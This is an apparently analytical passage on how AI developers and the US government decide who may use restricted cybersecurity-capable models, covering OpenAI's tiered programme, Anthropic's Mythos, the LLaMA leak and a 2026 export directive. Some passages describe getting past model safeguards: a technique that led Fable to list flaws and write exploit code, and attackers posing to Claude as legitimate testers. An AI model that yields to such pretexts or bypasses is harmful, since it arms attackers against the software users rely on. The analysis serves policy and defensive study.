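In August, both individuals and organizations could get access to Red. By the end of November, OpenAI accepted applications only from businesses, though it acknowledged that some individuals might have access "as an exception", which nobody could apply for. These individuals may be people whom OpenAI approved under the August rules and allowed to stay, so the exception isn't evidence of favouritism. But a newcomer with the same qualifications would now have to apply through a company.

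Marten could still apply for Blue, but it had become less useful to her. It reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but made no difference on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, for which OpenAI required Red.

Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-6 Cyber, a step above Red, to a small number of approved customers. A company that already has Red needs separate approval for it, and OpenAI must verify the company's security setup. A purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to any tier. Security firms that want to build the technology into their own products fill in a form, and OpenAI contacts those it considers a good fit.

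Getting access in one round can also help a company get it in the next. SpecterOps, a security company on the April list, was among the customers that tried GPT-5.6-Cyber before its August launch, and OpenAI's announcement quoted SpecterOps's chief technology officer praising the model. Months of responsible use give OpenAI better evidence that a company can be trusted than any application form could. But an equally careful company that missed the first round has no chance to produce that evidence.

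Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It announced the project with its launch partners already chosen, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so outsiders had no chance to apply beforehand. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but that description doesn't explain why one maintainer got in and another didn't.

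There was a good case for choosing this way. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the quickest way to protect users is to give the model first to the few organizations that can repair that software. Reviewing thousands of applications first would have delayed the repairs. Five of Glasswing's launch partners, including Cisco and CrowdStrike, were also on OpenAI's April list. The overlap could mean that both developers looked for the most useful defenders, or that both favoured their largest customers.

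### What ten programmes publish

Lavinda's study tests how clearly access programmes are described on their public pages. She began with 15 programmes for academic and nonprofit researchers and saved those pages on 19 September 2026. She left out two because they offered general cloud credits without mentioning AI, and three because their deadlines had passed. AI developers ran six of the remaining ten, a public agency ran one, and universities or a university consortium ran three. Each programme was then classified twice on the same ten points, both times with help from an AI model and without access to the results of the other pass.

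Lavinda expected many hidden conditions, meaning steps that the rules didn't list as requirements and that a researcher couldn't complete alone. Both passes found only three in the whole sample. Nine of the ten programmes stated eligibility conditions, but six gave no duration. Seven didn't report how much people used their access or what they achieved with it. Some published the number of awards, but Lavinda didn't count this as a measure of use because a researcher can win an award and never start.

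The public terms of eight or nine programmes didn't make clear that a researcher could start the planned work after receiving the award without a further step by their institution. This figure includes programmes whose terms were unclear, so it doesn't measure how many researchers met an obstacle.

The two passes produced different totals, 54 eligibility conditions in one and 37 in the other, mainly because one form can count as a single requirement or as several. The counts matched for only three of the ten programmes. Lavinda measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

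| Question | Programmes coded alike | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it accept only certain types of institution? | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| How long does access last? | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Who is responsible for use? | 6 of 10 | 0.36 |
| Can the researcher start without a further step? | 5 of 10 | 0.28 |
| How many conditions of eligibility are there? | 3 of 10 | 0.23 |

Lavinda published both sets of answers instead of reconciling them. The finding on duration is therefore much firmer than the one on responsibility. Even perfect agreement doesn't rule out error, since two passes that rely on similar AI models could make the same mistake.

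Her request to her university for the 25-seat workspace shows how access can be awarded without being used. She had limited the request to public or unrestricted information, which should have made it one of the easier cases, but the university still hadn't replied when she published. Meanwhile, the provider could count the seats as awarded. She proposed that programmes report the share of awards that lead to any use, the time from award to first use, and whether the project is still active after, say, 90 days.

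Most of the ten programmes in the sample give out credits, seats or computing time. The sample does not include Trusted Access for Cyber or Glasswing. The best study of published rules therefore mainly covers programmes where accepting the wrong applicant would do the least harm.

### Who gets to test models

Developers give a small group access to models before release. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart received GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing, and METR tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Even these evaluators often have little time to test, as the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

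Adan and colleagues screened more than 200 sources and examined 12 African projects that had evaluated AI systems or the methods for testing them. None of the projects documented access to a company's model before release or to the model's internals. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, relied on support from five short-term sources, each of which required a separate application.

None of the programmes that supported these projects, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, renewed long-term access automatically. Private contracts may be more generous. None of the commercial programmes published rules on what researchers could publish.

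Taking part in a test also doesn't guarantee access to the model. In an international exercise in July 2025, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform, and the published reports don't record Kenya running any model itself. They don't record Canada running one either, so a lack of national wealth can't fully explain this. The reports don't show whether either country wanted to run the models.

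Adan and colleagues rated only two of the 12 projects as highly independent, and these were also the only two that controlled both the design of their tests and the resources to run them. They concede that this result follows partly from how they define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

### The charge of favouritism

Critics say that a company that chooses its own examiners will prefer people who are friendly, well connected or both. Longpre and colleagues collected such complaints in 2024, and later studies give some reason to take them seriously. For example, Uhura, one of the African projects, received free credits from OpenAI and had several co-authors who worked there. This doesn't prove that the connection won them the credits, because OpenAI also gives credits to people with no such tie. Proving favouritism would require knowing who applied and comparing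 the success of equally good applicants with and without friends at the company.

Discretion over access can affect research even if the company selects people fairly. A researcher who must reapply next year may soften a report that would embarrass the company, or choose a less sensitive subject, without being asked to.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test companies' models in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for the testing. To keep the company from being the only judge of good faith, an independent body such as a university could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal afterwards.

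This would help people who already use a public model and fear losing their account. It wouldn't give Marten a version with fewer refusals, which she can get only if a company agrees to provide it. Someone would also have to tell researchers from criminals, which is hard because a criminal caught probing a model would claim to be a researcher too. Requiring people to report what they find helps, because few criminals would tell the company about a flaw they meant to use.

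Companies have serious security reasons to limit access. Evaluators with deep access could leak ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators could work out a model's secret design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or carry what they learn at one company to another. These risks justify refusing some people, but not favoring acquaintances. A company can give a stranger an account that closes automatically, limit it to what the project requires and record every action. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use such controls.

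Limited staff is a weaker excuse for ignoring ordinary applications. If 10,000 people applied in a year and each review took two hours, ten full-time reviewers could handle them all. Deep access takes more work, because the company's own engineers have to prepare the model, answer questions and protect its secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person for each evaluation, which would save some of that time. Even then, a company might only have the staff to support a few such projects at once, and would have to choose among them.

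Companies can also argue that impostors study written criteria. If a developer announced that three reported software flaws were enough for approval, an impostor could buy three from someone else. This risk justifies keeping some fraud checks secret, but not withholding every explanation. A developer can tell an applicant that a document was unreadable or that the research plan didn't include where the results would go, and an impostor would learn almost nothing useful from either.

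Another proposal would take the choice away from developers. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the levels of access and set the conditions for each. A body that sells no models would have less reason to reward a friendly researcher. But it could still favour famous institutions, and it would need its own way of deciding whom to trust.

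A developer could test for favouritism and still decide who gets access. For credit programmes, it could hide applicants' names and employers from half its reviewers and compare their decisions with those of the other half. If applicants from well-known laboratories did much better when reviewers could see who they were, reputation would be affecting the outcome, although some of that reputation might be deserved. This experiment would be harder to run for Daybreak Red, because the applicant's identity is a large part of what OpenAI has to judge.

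## Recorded access failures at AI developers

Three incidents since 2023 show some of the ways access to AI models goes wrong. Files that Meta had offered only to approved researchers ended up on a public forum. An unauthorized group used an Anthropic model meant only for selected organizations. OpenAI cut off security researchers it had already approved.

### Meta's LLaMA weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. OpenAI let people use GPT-3 only over the internet, but Meta gave approved researchers LLaMA's weights. Applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories filled in a form, and Meta decided case by case whether to approve them. The licence allowed only non-commercial research.

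By 3 March, anyone could download a copy of the weights through a link on the anonymous forum 4chan. The leak was public from the start, so nobody had to detect it. It is still not publicly known who posted the files. It may have been an approved researcher, which would make the approval a wrong grant, or someone unknown to Meta who got the files from a researcher, which would be onward sharing.

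Meta didn't publish how many people it had approved before the leak. It later reported more than 100,000 access requests, but many probably came after the leak, and not all were necessarily approved. With thousands of recipients, a leak would have been likely even if only one in 1,000 was willing to post the files.

Meta asked websites to remove copies but kept approving researchers. It defended how it had released the model as a balance between responsibility and openness. In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risk. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, whether or not they were researchers. The leak may have had little to do with that decision, since Meta also had commercial reasons to want other companies to build on its models.

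The leak did less harm than some critics had feared. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse dangerous requests, so the leak bypassed few safeguards, and the model was weak by today's standards. A leak could do more harm if the model can find and exploit flaws in web browsers by itself.

### Why a developer can't take weights back

When a developer closes an account on its own service, the user can no longer send requests from it but keeps any attack program the model has already written. Closing an account doesn't stop someone who has the model's weights, because they can run the model without sending requests to the developer.

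The files are also easy to copy. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a cheap portable drive. The smallest had about 7 billion, and people soon found they could round each weight to half a byte and still get useful answers. That version takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, and a week after the leak a programmer had it running on a laptop.

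Cutting off most unauthorized users helps much less when they have copies of a model's weights than when they share logins. If 1,000 people share logins and the developer cuts off 990 of them, it has stopped 99 per cent of the unauthorized use. If 1,000 people have the weights and the developer somehow gets 990 of them to delete their copies, the other ten can supply everyone again by the next day.

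Meta could revoke someone's licence to use LLaMA, but that person could still run their copy of the model. The licence mostly restrained the users Meta had least reason to worry about, such as universities and established companies, which obeyed it because they could be sued.

Meta could have made each researcher's copy slightly different, much as UK Biobank gave each project its own participant codes. Meta could then have traced a leaked copy to the person who received it, and a researcher with a career to lose might have been more careful. But tracing the leak would not have brought the files back, and it would have implicated the wrong person if a thief had taken them from a researcher's computer.

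### Strangers using Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to organizations it had chosen for Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that these were 11 outside launch partners and around 40 others. A handful of people in a private online forum began using the model without authorization that same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later.

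Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisals. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but its use of the model is less certain. Members had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), and they reportedly described themselves as curious. Anthropic might be able to check this account against its records of their requests, which Meta could not have done with LLaMA.

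Reports linked the breach to a contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one member of the forum worked for an outside firm that did evaluation work for Anthropic. The Next Web reported more cautiously that a contractor's employee appeared to have helped, at least in part.

Anthropic confirmed that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. The statement did not make clear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before journalists asked. Two days after the story broke, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg as saying that the group still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it is unclear what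 the company changed.

If the contractor's employee was allowed to use Mythos and let the others in, the breach was a case of onward sharing. If the employee was not authorized either, it was closer to a break-in, and choosing partners more carefully would not have helped. Either way, the breach came through a supplier, and none of the reports traced it to a Glasswing partner. Anthropic had selected organizations by reputation, but staff at firms that were never on the published list could also reach the model.

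David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the companies involved, and that a leak was bound to happen as the group grew. Lindner was estimating from outside, but a leak does become more likely as more people get access. If 50 organizations each give 40 people access, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing it, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent. With 200 organizations, it is 55 per cent.

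Anthropic later expanded access to about that size, adding roughly 150 organizations, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. There was a good argument for doing so despite the leak. Earlier partners had found more than 10,000 critical flaws, and Mozilla had already used Mythos to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic also expected competitors to have similar models within six to 12 months, perhaps without comparable safeguards, so each month a capable defender waited would have reduced its head start.

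Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. A foreign intelligence service has more skill and money than a group of hobbyists, so it may well have tried, but the hobbyists' success doesn't show that anyone else succeeded.

### Approved researchers locked out

Mistaken refusals seldom leave a record, but in August 2026 a group of approved users lost access at about the same time and compared their experiences publicly.

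OpenAI announced Daybreak Blue and Red, the two tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber, on 10 August. Nine days later, individuals with Blue access began to report that they had lost it. The forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* contains more than a dozen such reports. The programme's page invited these users to start verification, as though they had never applied. One of them had passed verification on 11 August, and another had been using the access for more than a month. Several had received no warning. One user checked the status data behind the page and found that OpenAI's system still listed both the account and the payment plan as eligible.

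A reply on OpenAI's behalf blamed "a technical issue" affecting "a limited set of users" and told them to look for an email with instructions for verifying again. Verifying again also failed for several of them. The system rejected one user three times and then allowed no further attempts. Another user exchanged more than 20 messages with automated support and learned only that it could not change or explain the account's status.

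Support staff confirmed to the user who started *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that a technical issue at OpenAI had caused the loss, and advised the user to reapply. When the new application failed, they said they could not restore the earlier approval because the system had now returned a "definitive eligibility result". The complaints don't show how many users recovered their access, because people who got it back quickly had less reason to post.

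By 20 August OpenAI had added an apology to its help pages, writing, "This was our error". It said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. The explanation could mean that the fix cancelled valid approvals, or that the original fault had let people through without a proper check, in which case OpenAI had reason to recheck them.

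Under either explanation, most of the withdrawals were probably wrong refusals, because refusing someone who would not have misused the access is wrong whether or not the first check worked. Suppose 500 people lost access and 2 per cent of them would have misused it, which is 100 times the rate assumed for applicants in earlier examples. The other 490 would still have been wrongly refused, at least for a time. The best argument for cutting everyone off is that an attacker who knew of a fault in the verification would have used it, so attackers might have been unusually common in this group. But Blue access had barely increased the share of advanced attack requests that OpenAI's models completed, so OpenAI could probably have left it on for a few days while it repeated the checks.

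A personal trust network is unlikely to fail like this, because an employee who knows Ilse Marten does not forget her when software fails. An automated system can lose hundreds of approvals at once, and the people who lose access may find that nobody has the authority to restore it.

*Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026) describes a case from before August. The user reports receiving an email on 7 July saying that OpenAI had removed access only because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. The email told the user to contact Support about any error, but Support said it couldn't override the verification result. This is only the user's account, but a lapsed paid plan is not evidence that someone has become dangerous.

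OpenAI promised to prevent the August fault from recurring. According to its help pages in November, affected users still had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. One user had suggested reviewing all the affected accounts as a group, since their problems had the same cause. The select agent programme, by contrast, had an appeal process that corrected a number of mistaken refusals.

### Misuse by people who passed the checks

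A cybersecurity programme most needs to avoid approving someone who then uses the model for an attack. Nothing in the LLaMA, Mythos or August cases shows a verified user doing this, but that doesn't mean it hasn't happened.

Developers publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. The case doesn't show that a vetting procedure failed, because they told this to the model and not to a human reviewer. But an attacker would be likely to make the same claim on an application form.

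To show how well its vetting works, a developer would have to report whether the owner of each closed account had passed verification, and for which tier. Describing only the attack and the attacker's country is not enough. Misuse of an ordinary account is evidence about the model's safeguards and monitoring, but not about how well the developer selects trusted users.

Misuse may also be harder to spot among verified users. When an ordinary user asks for help breaking into a system, a filter may block the request and alert someone. Verified security testers send similar requests every day, and the developer has relaxed some of the filters for them. The developer then has to work out whether a tester has permission to attack that particular system, which the request alone may not show. If a programme had two attackers and an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would miss both 25% of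 the time.

### Why there is no failure rate

| Case | Recorded failures | What is known about size | What a rate would also require |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | One public leak | Over 100,000 requests by July 2023 | People approved before the leak, and any private sharing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | One group of outsiders | About 50 organizations at launch | People with access, including contractors, and any undetected sharing |
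| Trusted Access for Cyber | "A limited set of users" lost access | OpenAI was expanding to thousands of individuals in April | Users affected, how many got access back, and honest applicants refused earlier |

For these programmes, neither the number of failures nor the number of people who could have failed is known. Mythos had one known leak and about 50 participating organizations, a rate of 2 per cent per organization. If 2,000 people had access and one of them shared it, the rate per person was 0.05 per cent. If the employee responsible worked for a contractor outside the programme, that person isn't among the 2,000. Both rates cover only the first two weeks, so neither can be compared with an annual rate.

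The number of people affected can be just as uncertain. Suppose Trusted Access had 5,000 individual users in August and 15 of them complained on the forum about losing access. If everyone affected complained, 0.3 per cent of users lost access. If only one in 20 did, 300 users lost it, or 6 per cent.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access, drawing on three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. Their seven categories of risk include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen logins and access that outlasts its purpose. The ratings can help a developer decide what to guard against first, but they are judgements of severity, not counts of incidents. Hurel and colleagues describe the risks as "poorly mapped" and say that developers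 restrict access because of this uncertainty, which leaves evaluators without information they need. The seven categories don't include this loss, because they all concern harm from granting access.

Developers probably detect only a minority of leaks, and nobody knows what share. The LLaMA leak became known because someone advertised it publicly, and the Mythos group showed journalists what it could do. A person who quietly passes a login to one colleague does neither. The true number of leaks could be twice the known number if developers detect half of them, or 20 times the known number if they detect one in 20.

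A developer with enough cases could estimate how many it is missing by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose its own monitoring finds eight misused accounts in a year, outsiders report six, and three accounts appear on both lists. Monitoring caught three of the six that outsiders reported, which suggests it catches about half of all misused accounts. The total would then be about 16, and since the two methods together found 11, about five went unnoticed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to find the same careless offenders, and the method can't be used when there is only one leak per programme.

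Developers could publish the basic figures without helping attackers much. The select agent programme, which controls access to pathogens such as anthrax, reports approvals, refusals, appeals, thefts and losses every year. An AI developer could also report how many applications it received, how often it withdrew access and how many of those withdrawals it later reversed. The strongest objection is that such figures could make careful companies look bad. A company that looks hard for misuse and finds 20 cases would appear ten times worse than one that hardly looks and finds two. Describing the monitoring alongside the counts would reduce this problem, but readers would still have to judge how good each company's monitoring was.

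Even good figures from these programmes would leave out access granted through personal networks, because Meta used application forms, Anthropic chose organizations, and OpenAI used automated checks. Some people once got the raw version of GPT-4 by sending a Slack message. Nobody outside OpenAI has a list of them, and OpenAI may not have one either. If one of them had lent the access to a friend, the friend would have had no reason to report it, and OpenAI might not have noticed anything unusual in the friend's requests.

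## Government control of access lists in 2026

Until June 2026, AI companies decided for themselves who could use their models. Within four weeks, US officials had barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models and gained a say in who could first use one of OpenAI's.

### The June order and the Anthropic directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order about models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified threshold to decide which models qualify. A developer can give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can "collaborate" with the government in choosing those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and a clause prohibits using that part of the order to create compulsory licensing.

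Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power, export control. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued a directive that barred every foreign national from two versions of a model Anthropic had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The directive applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

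Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a technique that researchers at Amazon had found for getting around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to list software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming more often.

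On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because Anthropic could confine it to a short list of organizations. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them itself.

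### About 20 approved customers

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit initial access to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No American AI company had received such a request before a launch.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI's public wording in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* was weaker. It describes a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials merely saw the list. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, put the number of approved customers at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had named. The limited release began on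 26 June. General release followed on 9 July, after OpenAI said the government had given it a green light, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

Officials can review 20 customers by hand. If each review took one official an eight-hour day, all 20 would take 160 hours. Reviewing 5,000 customers would take 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for 20 people, and the officials would need written rules to keep their decisions consistent.

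### Whether the danger justified it

The government's security case rests mainly on what these models can do. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials may also know things a company doesn't, for example that an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service.

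Critics mostly attacked the evidence against Fable. Anthropic gave the tasks from the Amazon report to older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

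Anthropic wanted its model back and Stamos works for an AI security company, so both have a stake in the dispute. But the letter contained no technical case to weigh against theirs, and Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The critics therefore have the better argument about this one technique. A more serious technique may still exist, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that defeats the safeguards broadly.

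The two developers objected to the process more than to government involvement. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair procedure. OpenAI accepted the limited release as a temporary step and said that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Trump's allies were divided. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, conceded that there was "some truth" in Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. But he also warned that the United States could lose its lead by restricting access, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

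### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In mid-July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. It is based in the Treasury and helps companies and agencies use AI to find flaws, decide which are most urgent and repair them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models. One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies, and one said that developers would need explicit approval for their partners in future. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, called any testing or meetings "voluntary" and said that "decisions on timing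 and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. Anthropic had to follow the directive, and it said that it restored Mythos 5 to some organizations after the government approved this. It added that it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners. These public statements are evidence that officials influenced at least one partner list.

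The evidence for Gold Eagle's role in choosing partners is much weaker. The executive order provides for the clearinghouse and trusted partners in separate sections, and *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, concluded that the launch didn't change the trusted-partner process. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the claim but took it from CNBC, so it isn't independent confirmation. CNBC's source may have described a plan that officials never carried out, or confused the two parts of the order.

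### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary review framework on 1 August. Three days later it discussed the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, and it decided not to make the text public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk". A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers would have to keep a model in a high-security environment and log who used it while the government reviewed it. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners were or whether foreign governments could qualify.

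Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document would keep changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction is sensible because a developer who knew the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, while a company could do little to abuse the knowledge that it must run a hospital or maintain widely used software to qualify.

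In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because those that attended the briefing can prepare for a review while smaller and open-source developers have to guess (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Some may stay out of the scheme because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

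The framework could make models whose weights anyone can download either more or less competitive. It appears not to cover them, which would spare their developers a delay of up to 30 days, but customers might then prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. These are predictions about incentives, and none of the reports identifies a small developer that has lost business.

Companies that wanted to use the models also had little information. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes trusted partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, although outsiders didn't know how the programme worked. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework. OpenAI was taking applications for its most permissive cybersecurity tier in late November, so company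 lists were still operating then, but this doesn't show whether officials still approved the names on them.

### How the process does on the four tests

The trusted partner process fails the test of published criteria. The order gives two aims, secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure, and a bank, a software firm and a university could each claim to serve both. Ilse Marten couldn't tell from the order whether her college might qualify.

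The unpublished framework might do better on the other tests. Officials may record a reason for each decision, but the only records described in press accounts are logs of who uses a model during the review. The 30-day limit applies to the government's own early access, not to a partner's approval, which may or may not expire. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A refused company could still appeal by writing to an official, but it would need to know which one. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, said the arrangement lacks law, process and oversight.

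Governments can control access more openly. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model under powers set out in a published law. But those powers concern the regulator's own access and wouldn't help a company that wants to become a partner. The select agent programme is a closer model. Laboratories and the FBI divide the choice of who gets access there, and developers and officials could divide the choice of AI users in the same way.

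### Personal connections in Washington

Company heads dealt directly with senior officials. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick two days before the limited release, and later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic also took part in talks, but on worse terms. The Pentagon had designated it a national security risk, and the company was suing over the designation.

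The dates only slightly support the idea that OpenAI's better relations got its model released sooner. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release, and Fable was offline for 19. The cases also differed because officials acted against Fable over a specific bypass. The government approved Mythos 5 for some users while the lawsuit was still running. Meetings between ministers and company heads are also normal when a government is negotiating with an industry.

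The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that the president could secretly give early access to the Republican National Committee and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. The think tank does not claim that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review such decisions. Outsiders cannot check for favouritism without the names of the 20 or so GPT-5.6 customers or of those officials turned down.

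Government control probably didn't replace the developers' networks. OpenAI appears to have proposed its partners and the government to have approved them, in which case an unknown company needed the approval of both. If OpenAI accepted 80 per cent of good applicants and officials accepted 80 per cent of those, only 64 per cent would get access. The second check would prevent wrong grants only if officials noticed something OpenAI had missed.

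The government could also open access to organizations that AI developers don't know. The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. If officials did so under published rules, a small hospital would no longer need a personal contact at an AI company to get access.

### Nationality as an access rule

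A company can apply a nationality rule without judging anyone's character, and once it has collected passports, a computer can apply the rule to a million users as easily as to ten. Anthropic hadn't collected passports, so it responded to a ban on some users by suspending access for everyone. Under the American "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. After the directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

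The best argument for barring foreigners is that foreign intelligence services are among the most capable attackers and may find it easier to use their own citizens. But nationality is a poor predictor of whether any one applicant will misuse a model. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 4,000 of them foreign, and that 20 in 10,000 foreigners would misuse the model, compared with 2 in 10,000 Americans. Barring foreigners would stop eight of the 9.2 expected attackers and refuse 3,992 harmless people, or 499 for each attacker stopped. There would still be a 70 per cent chance of at least one attacker among the 6,000 Americans. If foreigners were no more likely than Americans to misuse the model, the rule would refuse about 5,000 harmless people for each attacker it stopped.

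Nobody knows whether foreigners are more dangerous than Americans. Herbig's espionage study can't be used to compare the two groups because it covered only American citizens, but it does show that foreign services can recruit Americans. An attacker could also borrow or steal an American's login.

The June directive made no exception for allies, and it also barred foreign employees of the company that had built the models. If Marten were Dutch, it would have shut her out however good her record was. According to RUSI, the episode showed allied countries that they could lose a leading model overnight, which may push them towards building their own or relying on models they can download. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, said Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses,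 but he thought no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider.

The select agent law has a much narrower nationality rule, aimed at states that sponsor terrorism. The government could similarly limit a ban on access to AI models to a few countries, or use nationality only to decide who needs a closer check. Marten would then have to answer more questions, but she could still get access.
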